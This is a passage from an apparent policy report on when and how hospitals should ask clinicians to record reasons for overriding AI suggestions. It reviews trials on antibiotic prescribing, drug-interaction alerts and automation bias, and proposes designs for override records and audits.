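The main evidence that required reasons change clinicians' decisions comes from research on antibiotics, which doctors often prescribe for colds, bronchitis and flu even when the drugs will not help. Meeker and colleagues published a trial in JAMA in 2016 with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All of the clinicians learned the prescribing guidelines, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to none, one or more of three interventions for 18 months. The first, called accountable justification,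 showed the guideline in the prescribing software when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses and asked for a written justification. The second suggested different treatments, and the third was a monthly email comparing each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers.

Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the controls. It fell 7.0 percentage points further with accountable justification than without it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), according to the review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. A smaller pilot by the same researchers had found no significant effect, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a halving of the odds.

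The researchers then stopped the interventions and followed the clinicians for another year, covering 7,489 visits. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports how inappropriate prescribing rates changed.

| Group | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
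| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

After the prompts stopped, the justification group's lead over the controls shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. Only the peer-comparison group still did significantly better than the controls. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the peer-comparison emails may have led clinicians to see themselves as careful prescribers. A hospital should therefore expect a required reason to work only while the prompt is running. It could add feedback on performance, which *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* also found to be among the more consistent ways of reducing unnecessary antibiotics for children.

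The trial is good evidence that having to write a reason deters people. But it counted only illnesses for which antibiotics were inappropriate, so the deterrent pushed clinicians toward the right decision. If an AI suggestion is wrong, the same pressure would push clinicians to accept it.

### An alert that delayed treatment

A stronger deterrent can harm patients even when the computer's advice is usually right. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both greatly increases the risk of bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the hospitals' usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened, or a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, this alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately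 inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) under the usual procedure. The university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because two patients had waited too long for the antibiotic they needed and two had waited too long for warfarin they needed. None of the four was harmed.

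At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders. The alert therefore stopped about 85 more, with one delayed treatment for every 21 of these. The figures leave out the bleeds the alert prevented, so they don't show whether it did more good than harm, but they do show that even a well-founded warning has legitimate exceptions. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year there still received both drugs, sometimes for a good reason such as HIV.

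A weaker alert may have no effect. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to it, but it worked no better than a commercial alert that required no response.

In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said hospitals should use hard alerts, which block an order, "extremely judiciously", for cases with no acceptable alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Hospitals let clinicians override AI suggestions because the AI may be wrong, so overrides are rarely cases of this kind. A form that asks for a reason should therefore never stop a clinician from acting.

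### Whether accountability makes people check

Requiring a reason for an override is meant to make people look more carefully because they expect to explain themselves. Psychologists have tested this idea in flight simulators. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 40 students monitored an aircraft's gauges and map while a computer aid gave them instructions. The researchers told the students that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and 23.1% of the students followed all six.

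In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) links that result to its own studies, in which people who earned money for correct answers asked the AI for advice less, overrode it more and answered more accurately. But the AI's advice in those studies was usually wrong, so overriding it was likely to help. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle. Students with a 60% reliable aid made more errors than those with an 80% reliable one, but only when they were not accountable for their performance.

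Professionals responded less to being made accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable in a simulator, and their performance did not change significantly. Whether pilots already felt accountable did matter. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* likewise found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so a hospital can't assume that a form will make clinicians feel accountable.

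Scrutiny can also make people take more care to protect their reputation than to make a good decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied American judges who decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial. Just before the vote, judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and the number of released defendants who missed court or reoffended changed little. A clinician who expects blame for disagreeing with the AI has a similar reason to agree with it.

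### If only disagreement takes effort

The main objection to requiring a reason for an override is that it can encourage clinicians to accept the AI's suggestions. Under the simplest version of the rule, accepting a suggestion takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation. Some RadPlan users were tempted to accept its plans even when they could reject them without explanation, so the rule would add to an existing bias.

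In *Clinician in the loop*, an essay in The BMJ, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the patient's cancer treatment will have been delayed and the doctor may be liable. A hospital could waive the written reason, but that would remove only the documentation burden.

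Kentucky's courts provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. From June 2011, a state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring bail money. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which in practice could be as brief as saying "flight risk" to a court official on the phone. The state used the same risk score before and after the law took effect, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score.

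Among about 131,000 cases, the recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to waive bail money for defendants near the cut-off. It also raised the share released without bail money by about 15 percentage points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges learned nothing new from the score in these cases. Albright suggests the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to it if a released defendant committed a crime.

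Yet the judges often overruled the recommendation. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge departed from the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

Kentucky introduced the recommendation and the required reason together, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from requiring a reason. The figures do suggest that having to say a few words does little to deter people with strong opinions. The reasons may also be of little use to a colleague, since "flight risk" could justify almost any refusal. Clinicians may have more to fear than judges if they wrongly override a suggestion, so the objection to requiring reasons could be more serious in medicine. But no trial has compared how often clinicians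 in a hospital accepted wrong suggestions before and after it began requiring reasons for overrides.

### Asking about acceptances too

The most direct remedy is to ask for a reason whether the clinician accepts or rejects the suggestion. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tested this in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) with university students who had written short research proposals. An AI gave each student eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed, such as one that cited a made-up theory and another that recommended irrelevant data. About half of the 129 students in the main comparison only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

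| Suggestions accepted | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer bad suggestions without rejecting more good ones. A hospital would want this selective effect, and it is better evidence than the antibiotic trial that requiring a reason makes people think again, because that trial could not show whether people reconsidered or avoided the form.

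The students' reasons were often poor. They justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "stronger evidence" and "worth adding", or repeated the benefits the AI had stated. Their reasons for rejecting bad suggestions were sometimes equally poor ("I don't need it"). Tao and colleagues could not tell whether students who gave such answers had thought carefully. Having to write a reason may therefore improve decisions even when nobody learns anything from reading it.

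The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much time giving reasons takes. Among students who did not simply accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds when reasons were required and 121 seconds when they were not, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. Half of the suggestions were flawed, whereas a good clinical tool might be wrong one time in twenty. If the same percentages applied to 100 suggestions from that tool, clinicians would spend about 37 extra minutes giving reasons and make 1.2 fewer wrong acceptances. That much time is easily justified to prevent an overdose, but not to prevent a typing error in a letter.

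There is also an ethical argument for asking clinicians why they accepted an AI tool's answer. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* that when nobody can explain how a tool reaches its answers, clinicians should at least be able to justify relying on them. If clinicians give reasons only when they disagree with the tool, the record won't show why they relied on it in other cases.

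Clinicians may start overriding good suggestions to look independent. In an experiment described in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who were concerned about how they appeared to others followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance dropped. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, but the answers they kept instead were right only about 25% of the time. Asking clinicians "Why did you rely on the AI?" could have the same effect. "What did you check?" would be safer, because they can answer it equally well whether they agreed or disagreed with the AI.

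A department could limit the work by asking for reasons on only a random sample of high-risk acceptances. But if it asked for a reason on every override and one acceptance in ten, overriding would still take ten times as much writing as accepting, on average. Sampling would show how people justify their acceptances, but it would not remove the incentive to accept.

### Recording the clinician's view first

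The software can record the clinician's opinion before showing the AI's and, if the two conflict, require a reason for the final decision, whichever side the clinician takes. This removes the incentive to accept the AI's opinion just to avoid writing. The endocrinologist would enter "benign cyst", see the AI's warning, and then write a sentence whether or not they ordered a biopsy.

Committing to an opinion first also seems to improve the decision. It is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that interrupt the habit of accepting suggestions automatically. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier research that these techniques reduce automation bias more reliably than AI explanations do, at least for single decisions. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Co-Defining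 Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which seeing biased AI predictions made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not prevent this. It also notes that cognitive forcing makes software less pleasant or convenient to use.

A first opinion also shows whether a clinician who accepted the AI's suggestion had already reached the same conclusion independently or changed their mind. Only a change of mind reveals anything about deference, so *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures reliance on AI only in cases where the person initially disagreed with it. The paper also proposes combining independent human and AI judgments instead of showing people the AI's advice. This approach could suit yes-or-no findings on scans better than treatment plans.

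Clinicians could avoid having to give a reason by entering a vague first opinion, such as "uncertain", that doesn't conflict with the AI's. The prompt should therefore ask for a definite answer where the task allows one. Where a first opinion would take too long, as with a full radiotherapy plan, the clinician could instead record the plan's two or three essential goals before opening the AI's draft.

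### What clinicians have time to supervise

The BMJ essay's objection would still apply to a system that asked clinicians to do this for every output. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Relying on this review assumes that people already at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software.

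In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in The Lancet, Abulibdeh (2026) similarly argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce oversight to a cursory approval. According to a commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, real oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Having to write a reason provides none of these, and it will leave a doctor who is already rushing through approvals with less time to read each one.

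*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) questions whether the human check is always worth having, because AI working alone can outscore people who use it, as it did in Wu and colleagues' study. If a department's own tests showed the same for a particular task, it might want to discourage overrides there, and requiring a reason would be a mild way to do so. The same requirement would do harm where staff and the AI perform about equally well, or where the AI's mistakes are more dangerous than theirs.

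Required reasons therefore cannot be the main protection against a faulty tool. The developer and the hospital have to find systematic errors through testing and monitoring, and keep the tool away from tasks it does badly. It is best to require reasons only for the few decisions where a pause might change the outcome or a colleague will need to know what happened.

### A rule for when to ask

Clinicians should not have to decide whether an override needs a form while a patient is waiting. The department can make most of these decisions in advance by classifying each kind of suggestion by how much harm a wrong decision could do and whether anyone could reverse it in time. It should also define what counts as a large disagreement between the clinician and the AI, which might be a twofold difference in a drug dose or a scan finding that one classifies as harmless and the other as cancer.

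| Possible harm from a wrong decision | Disagreement | When to give a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or easy to correct | Any | Never |
| Serious, but reversible before it happens | Small | Never |
| Serious, but reversible before it happens | Large | By the end of the day |
| Serious and hard to reverse | Small | By the end of the day |
| Serious and hard to reverse | Large | Before the decision takes effect |
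| Serious, in an emergency | Any | After the emergency, by the end of the shift |

Where the software has recorded a clinician's first opinion, the requirement to give a reason applies to switching to the AI's view as well as to overriding it. Where it has not, the department can ask for reasons for overrides and for a random sample of acceptances in the same categories, and monitor whether clinicians accept wrong AI recommendations more often.

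The thyroid case involves a large disagreement about a possible cancer, but the reason can wait until the end of the day if the doctor can recheck the nodule before a delay would do harm. Waiting lets the doctor focus on the patient. Radiotherapy is different because nobody can take back a dose. If a radiation oncologist replaces the AI's draft plan with one that gives the bladder much more radiation, they should record the reason before the first treatment, while a physicist can still question it.

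If the AI advises waiting for a test result before treating suspected sepsis, the doctor should be able to override it and give antibiotics immediately. One click on "urgent" should be enough to postpone the form for recording a reason. A reason written afterwards can't change what was done, and knowing the outcome may unconsciously change how the doctor explains the decision. But the next team can still read why the patient got the drug, and postponing the form avoids delays like those that ended the warfarin trial. If doctors mark many routine cases as urgent, the department should first check whether the form is too long or appears too often.

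The rule should require little writing. Suppose a department receives 400 AI suggestions a month. Forty concern serious, hard-to-reverse decisions, and in ten of those the clinician's first opinion conflicts with the AI's suggestion. Writing ten reasons at a minute each would take ten minutes a month. Writing a reason for all 400 would take almost two and a half hours, even at the students' 22 seconds each, and most of the reasons would concern decisions that nobody doubted.

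If a clinician closes the form without giving a reason, the software should still carry out their decision. It can notify a colleague, who asks for the reason the next day.

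## What an override record should contain

The hospital's software already holds the patient's details, the time, the AI suggestion and the final decision, so it can add them to the override record automatically. The clinician then adds only the reason for the override, which no computer log contains, and sometimes how sure they are.

### Fields the software can fill in

The invented example below concerns a man with prostate cancer who once had a kidney transplant. Surgeons usually place the new kidney in the pelvis, close to the area that prostate radiotherapy has to treat. In the AI's draft plan, beams pass through the transplanted kidney.

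| Field | Who supplies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and task | Software | Patient 4471, prostate cancer, drafting the dose plan from the scan of 5 March |
| AI system and version | Software | Planning system 4.2, pelvis settings of 1 February |
| Clinician's first opinion, if recorded | Software | Goals: full dose to the prostate, spare the transplanted kidney |
| AI suggestion as shown | Software | Draft 1, with its dose summary and any warnings |
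| Time and user | Software | 9 March, 10:42, radiation oncologist |
| Final action | Software | Draft 1 rejected, plan 2 approved |
| Reason | Clinician | One code and one sentence |
| Confidence, where useful | Clinician | Sure, fairly sure or unsure |

The patient context should record what data the AI had at the time, such as which scan it used and how old the blood results were. Otherwise nobody can later check a claim that the AI lacked information.

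*Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for examining tissue samples, recommends recording a stable model version with every output. The supplier's version number may not be enough, because a hospital can change a system's settings, the instructions it gives a language model or the documents the model searches without changing the model itself. The override record should identify those as well.

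The software also has to keep a copy of the suggestion as the clinician saw it, because running the AI again may not reproduce it. The supplier may have updated the model, someone may have corrected the patient's data, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In the kidney case, the original dose summary does not list the transplanted kidney, which a dosimetrist outlines after the doctor rejects the draft. If the software then recalculates the draft, the new summary will include a high kidney dose, and a reviewer might conclude that the doctor had seen a clear warning.

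Screen layout can matter too. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, could not determine how the number of reasons on the screen, or the need to scroll, had affected clinicians' choices, because hospitals had not consistently recorded how their screens changed over time.

*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* proposes an automatic log of the time, the user, the question, the sources the AI retrieved and its reasoning steps. The log identifies the final output by a reference number and stores patient data as hashes, which are codes that can reveal tampering but cannot be turned back into the data. A reviewer would therefore also need the output itself and access to the original data. The reasoning steps are worth saving if the clinician saw them, but as Lu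 and colleagues point out, they may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

Lu and colleagues also warn that audit logs can contain patient information, so hospitals should protect them like any other clinical data and avoid needless copies. A link to the scan is enough if it leads to the exact version the AI used.

Asking clinicians how confident they are is useful when later events will test their judgment, such as when a doctor calls a thyroid nodule harmless and the AI flags it as cancer. An entry of "unsure" gives the next doctor a reason to look again. The form should leave the question out when a patient has refused a treatment, because there is nothing to be unsure about.

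### What clinicians enter when drug alerts ask for a reason

For years, hospitals have asked doctors to give a reason when they override a drug-interaction alert. Doctors can usually pick a reason from a menu or type their own. Wright and colleagues collected a year of these alerts from ten US health-care organisations. Clinicians overrode 91% of the 3.1 million alerts and gave a coded reason for 71% of the overrides.

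The ten menus contained 177 different reasons, and half were unrelated to drug interactions. Clinicians could explain overriding an interaction alert with "Patient is NOT pregnant" or "Barrett's esophagus", a condition of the gullet. Many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert, in some cases because their software allowed only one. Clinicians chose irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times, so some evidently did not read the menu or could not find the reason they wanted.

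One site offered 100 reasons, and its clinicians gave one for only 12% of overrides. Wright and colleagues suggest that people faced with a long list may pick at random or skip the question. But a short list does not guarantee answers either. Two sites offered three reasons each, and clinicians gave one for 8% of overrides at the first site and 82% at the second. Two more sites required a reason and got one every time, but that does not show the reasons were true.

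A menu may also omit the clinician's actual reason. Only half of the sites offered the type of reason chosen most often, that the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions. At the other sites, a clinician who planned to do that had to choose another reason or leave the field blank.

Clinicians often choose an override reason that is easy to select but explains nothing. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that clinicians chose "physician approved override" for 43.3% of overrides and gave no reason for another 37.7%. In about four out of five cases, then, the record showed only that someone had overridden the alert.

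Some common reasons for overriding an alert are promises to do something later. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors in another Saudi hospital most often said they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists the same two among the usual reasons for overriding interaction alerts. Selecting "will monitor" does not order a blood test, and a busy doctor may forget to order one. Only one of the ten US sites had linked any such reason to an action, and only for a few drug pairs. If an override calls for a follow-up test, the form should let the clinician order it there.

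### Whether the reasons were good ones

An accurate reason may not justify an override. A patient may have taken two drugs together before, but that does not guarantee that the combination is safe now. Researchers therefore judge overrides against the patient's notes. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed 496 primary care overrides this way and judged 158 (32%) inappropriate, most often because the drugs could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to excess serotonin.

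How often overrides are appropriate depends heavily on the kind of alert. A study reported in Medicare Web's *Almost half of EHR medication alerts overrides are inappropriate* (2017) found that about 60% of overrides were appropriate overall, but only 2.2% were for alerts recommending a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. Wright and colleagues conclude from earlier research that clinicians are often right when they call a drug interaction insignificant or say that the benefit outweighs the risk. The same reason code could therefore be more trustworthy for some kinds of alert than for others.

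Reviewers can agree on which overrides were justified if they have clear criteria and the full notes. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys. It reports that reviewers who had more information than an override code reached agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

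Drug alerts are an imperfect guide to AI suggestions. Many are false alarms, and doctors see them several times a day. A department that asks clinicians to explain only high-risk overrides will ask far less often. Clinicians may take a rare question more seriously, but nobody has tested this.

### Codes and free text

Codes are quick to enter and easy to count. Free text can explain a particular case, but clinicians often leave it out. In the study by Slight and colleagues, clinicians chose "other" for 98 overrides and explained only 18. At the two Saudi hospitals, fewer than 0.5% of overrides had any free text, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Making the box compulsory does not solve this, because earlier studies cited by Wright and colleagues found that people often typed a space or random characters to get past it.

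Typed comments also create a privacy problem. Wright and colleagues did not collect them because their earlier work had found that such comments contained patients' personal information and sometimes passwords. Yet in a separate study of other kinds of alert, they found the comments highly informative.

Even a sensible reason may not help the person who has to act on it. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) note in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* that prescribers' reasons are often ambiguous to the pharmacists who review the orders. For example, a pharmacist who reads "benefit outweighs risk" still doesn't know what the benefit is.

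The best record of a high-risk override is one code plus one sentence giving the reason. The department can use the codes to group similar cases when it looks for faults in the AI, and a colleague can read the sentence to understand the individual case. A list of seven codes should be enough to start with.

| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI lacked information | A relevant fact was missing from the data the AI received | The patient must leave the country before the course would end |
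| Input was wrong | The AI received a fact, but it was incorrect or out of date | The scan was taken before the patient's operation |
| Patient's preference | The patient made an informed choice against the suggestion | The patient wants a shorter course |
| Unusual anatomy or condition | The data were correct, but the AI handled an uncommon feature badly | A transplanted kidney lies in the pelvis |
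| Guideline conflict | The suggestion breaks a guideline or local protocol that applies | The draft exceeds the department's limit for the bowel |
| Suspected malfunction | The output is impossible or inconsistent, or the software behaved abnormally | The highest dose falls outside the tumour |
| Other | None of the above is the main reason | The sentence must explain it |

When a case fits two codes, the clinician can choose by asking what would have had to change for the suggestion to be acceptable. The AI lacked information if adding a missing fact would have been enough, and the input was wrong if an entry needed correcting. In the kidney case, the scan was correct and showed the kidney, so "unusual anatomy" fits best.

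The list of reasons omits "clinical judgment" because it applies to every override. It also omits "urgent" because a clinician in an emergency can fill in the form later. A more serious gap is that no code covers cases where the doctor and the AI have the same facts but weigh them differently. For example, a radiation oncologist might accept a higher dose to the bladder to protect the bowel, though both plans meet the guidelines. Such cases belong under "other" at first, but if they turn out to be common, the department should add a code for a different balance of benefits and harms. A similar reason, "benefit outweighs risk", made up 18% of the reasons in the US data.

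Before launch, two clinicians could separately code 20 past overrides and rewrite any definition they often disagree on. The form should have no preselected answer. The department could also reverse the order of the codes on half of its computers. If clinicians choose a code much more often when it is listed first, they are not choosing carefully.

### Two records of the same override

Here are two versions of the record for the patient with the transplanted kidney.

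| Field | Useless record | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggestion | Draft 1 (overwritten) | Draft 1 as shown on 9 March, with no kidney in the dose summary |
| Final action | Modified | Draft 1 rejected, plan 2 approved |
| Code | Other | Unusual anatomy or condition |
| Reason | "Clinical judgment." | "Transplanted kidney in right pelvis. AI did not outline it and sent beams through it. New plan avoids it; bladder dose is higher but within limits." |
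| Confidence | Blank | Sure |

The useful reason includes a fact that a colleague can check on the scan and links it to a specific fault in the draft. It also gives the new plan's drawback for the patient, a higher dose to the bladder. A quick way to recognise a useless reason is to check whether it would be just as accurate in any other patient's record, as "clinical judgment" would be.

The AI's stored draft matters as much as the doctor's sentence, because a reviewer can use it to confirm that the AI left the kidney out. If the software has overwritten the draft, the reviewer has to rely on the doctor's account.

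### Two working designs

Staff helped design the who-what-when-why log that Ehsan and colleagues added to RadPlan. In the second workshop, they marked on mock-ups which events the log should include, how it should display colleagues' reasons and where it should go to avoid cluttering the planning screen. Only clinicians could read it, and they could hide their names.

The log was most useful for recording facts unavailable to the AI, such as a foreign patient's visa, which could limit the choice of treatment. But after several weeks of use, staff reviewing the log marked places where the reasons seemed inadequate, so even people who had asked for better explanations did not always write them.

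The team also used the log to resist a staff cut. One radiation oncologist said that in one month it had helped them catch 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. In a later workshop, a dosimetrist described documenting each rejection as "building a case file for my own necessity". This gives staff a motive to record their reasons, but also to dwell on the AI's failures. Storing a copy of each AI suggestion lets a reviewer check whether the criticism is fair.

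*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal rule at a hospital in Shenzhen, China. A language model there suggests a "syndrome differentiation", the pattern of signs and symptoms that guides treatment in traditional Chinese medicine. The software first compares the suggestion with the patient's symptoms and test results and raises an alert if they conflict. A licensed physician with at least three years' experience in the specialty then reviews the suggestion alongside the original data.

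The physician can accept the suggestion, modify it, or reject it and write a new one. The physician must record a reason for any modification, and the system logs every override automatically. The patient's record always contains the version the physician approved, so the log has to keep the AI's original so that people can compare the two.

As described, the rule requires a reason for changing part of a suggestion but not for rejecting all of it. A hospital that copies the rule should require a reason in both cases, because a complete rejection may reveal a more serious fault. Peng and colleagues show how a hospital can build the rule into routine work. They report results for the ward as a whole, such as nurses' time and patients' satisfaction, so their study does not show that the recorded reasons improved anyone's care.

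### How long the record takes

Suppose a department has 60 overrides a month, of which 20 are high-risk. At 45 seconds each, recording reasons for those 20 would take 15 minutes a month. Recording them for all 60 would take 45 minutes, and the extra half-hour would be spent on decisions that could do little harm.

The best measured times come from Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), who timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts over 17 months in Duke University's health system for *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*. When clinicians had to type an answer or choose one from a menu, the alert stayed open for a median of 7.1 seconds in hospital and 6.0 in clinics. A quarter of the hospital answers took 15 seconds or more. Accepting an alert with one click took 2.2 seconds in hospital and 3.5 in clinics.

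Forty-five seconds is therefore about enough time to choose a code and write a useful sentence. The reason in the kidney example has 26 words, which take 39 seconds at 40 words a minute, and choosing the code takes a few seconds more. If the department asked only for codes, 20 records would take less than two and a half minutes. That would save about 12 minutes a month, but the department would no longer have the explanations.

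The Duke figures are a limited guide because they leave out drug-interaction alerts, which the researchers could not time accurately, and few of the alerts would have needed as much thought as rejecting a treatment plan. The figures are also medians, which an occasional slow answer barely affects. One five-minute note adds as much work as almost seven 45-second notes, so a department should measure its own average.

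The department should also keep measuring response times for at least three months. When Duke introduced an alert that asked doctors to explain a patient's high blood pressure or say what they planned to do, the median response took 10 seconds for the first two months and 6 seconds from the third. The doctors may have become more efficient, or they may have stopped thinking about the question. A department that sees a similar drop can tell which happened by reading a few of the later answers.

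Elias and colleagues found that a typical clinician spent less than a minute a month on pop-up alerts, and they suspect that interruptions cause more of the frustration than lost time does. By that reasoning, the main drawback of asking about all 60 overrides is 40 extra interruptions. Saving the form until the end of the day, where the rule allows it, avoids those interruptions.

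## Auditing the records within a fixed time budget

An override record shows that a clinician disagreed with the AI. Someone has to review the case to find out who was right, and a department has time to review only some cases. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Clinician followed the AI | Clinician overrode the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | Right acceptance | Wrong override |
| AI was wrong | Wrong acceptance | Right override |

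An audit of overrides misses the cases in which clinicians accepted wrong advice from the AI, which are the errors that automation bias produces. Good training does not remove the need to look for these errors. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy.

### What a falling override rate can mean

Suppose a department receives 400 AI plans a month and overrides 60 of them. A year later it overrides 30. The drop could mean that the AI has improved or that staff have stopped checking its plans.

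| | Wrong AI plans | Wrong plans overridden | Right plans overridden | All overrides | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 48 | 12 | 60 | 12 |
| A year later, with better AI | 20 | 16 | 14 | 30 | 4 |
| A year later, with weaker scrutiny | 60 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 36 |

The override rate halves from 15% to 7.5% whether the AI has improved or staff have stopped checking. But wrong acceptances fall from 12 to 4 if the AI has improved, and rise to 36 if staff have stopped checking.

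Reviewing the 30 overrides would mislead the department further. At the start, 80% of overrides were right (48 of 60). If scrutiny has weakened, 80% are still right (24 of 30), so the department would see no change. If the AI has improved, only 53% are right (16 of 30), so staff would appear to have got worse even though patients were safer.

A published example shows how easily a lower override rate can pass for progress. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that a new scoring method cut overrides from 87.64% to 33.29% across 6,689 cases of heart and circulatory disease. They describe this as a fall in clinicians' overrides, but no clinician took part. A language model wrote diagnoses for old hospital records from 2001 to 2012, and a formula then scored each one:

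score = a × confidence + b × similarity + c × length

Confidence is the model's rating of its own answer. Similarity measures how closely the answer matches the diagnosis in the patient's record, and the length term favours answers of 30 to 100 characters. Any score below a threshold counted as an "override". The override rate fell because the researchers tuned the formula.

The formula can also pass a wrong diagnosis. When the model rates its own explanation as highly transparent, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.55. An answer of suitable length with full confidence and a similarity of only 0.1 would score:

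0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.73

That answer is accepted even though it barely resembles the recorded diagnosis. Yu and colleagues do not report how many of the accepted diagnoses were wrong. A hospital also could not use the formula on a new patient, because the similarity term needs the true diagnosis. Yu and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and plan to compare it with physicians' real decisions. Until they do, the fall to 33.29% is not evidence about clinicians' trust or patients' safety.

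### Weekly counts, monthly cases and quarterly decisions

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring them in use. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

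Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports that none of the 12 deployment studies in another review described a formal system for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot check how the studies were chosen. A hospital may also supervise a tool without writing about it. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a study of two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service, found that routes for handling disagreements between clinicians and the AI were unclear, and that few criteria were set in advance for monitoring a tool or stopping its use.

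A department can divide the work into three parts, most of which need little staff time.

Every week, software reports the number of AI suggestions, acceptances, overrides and missing reasons, broken down by task, type of patient and software version. The breakdown matters because, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns, totals can hide clinically important errors. For example, an overall override rate of 15% could include a rate of 60% for patients with unusual anatomy.

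Every month, a clinician reads a small set of cases: every high-risk override and a random sample of high-risk acceptances. The reviewer should not have worked on any of them.

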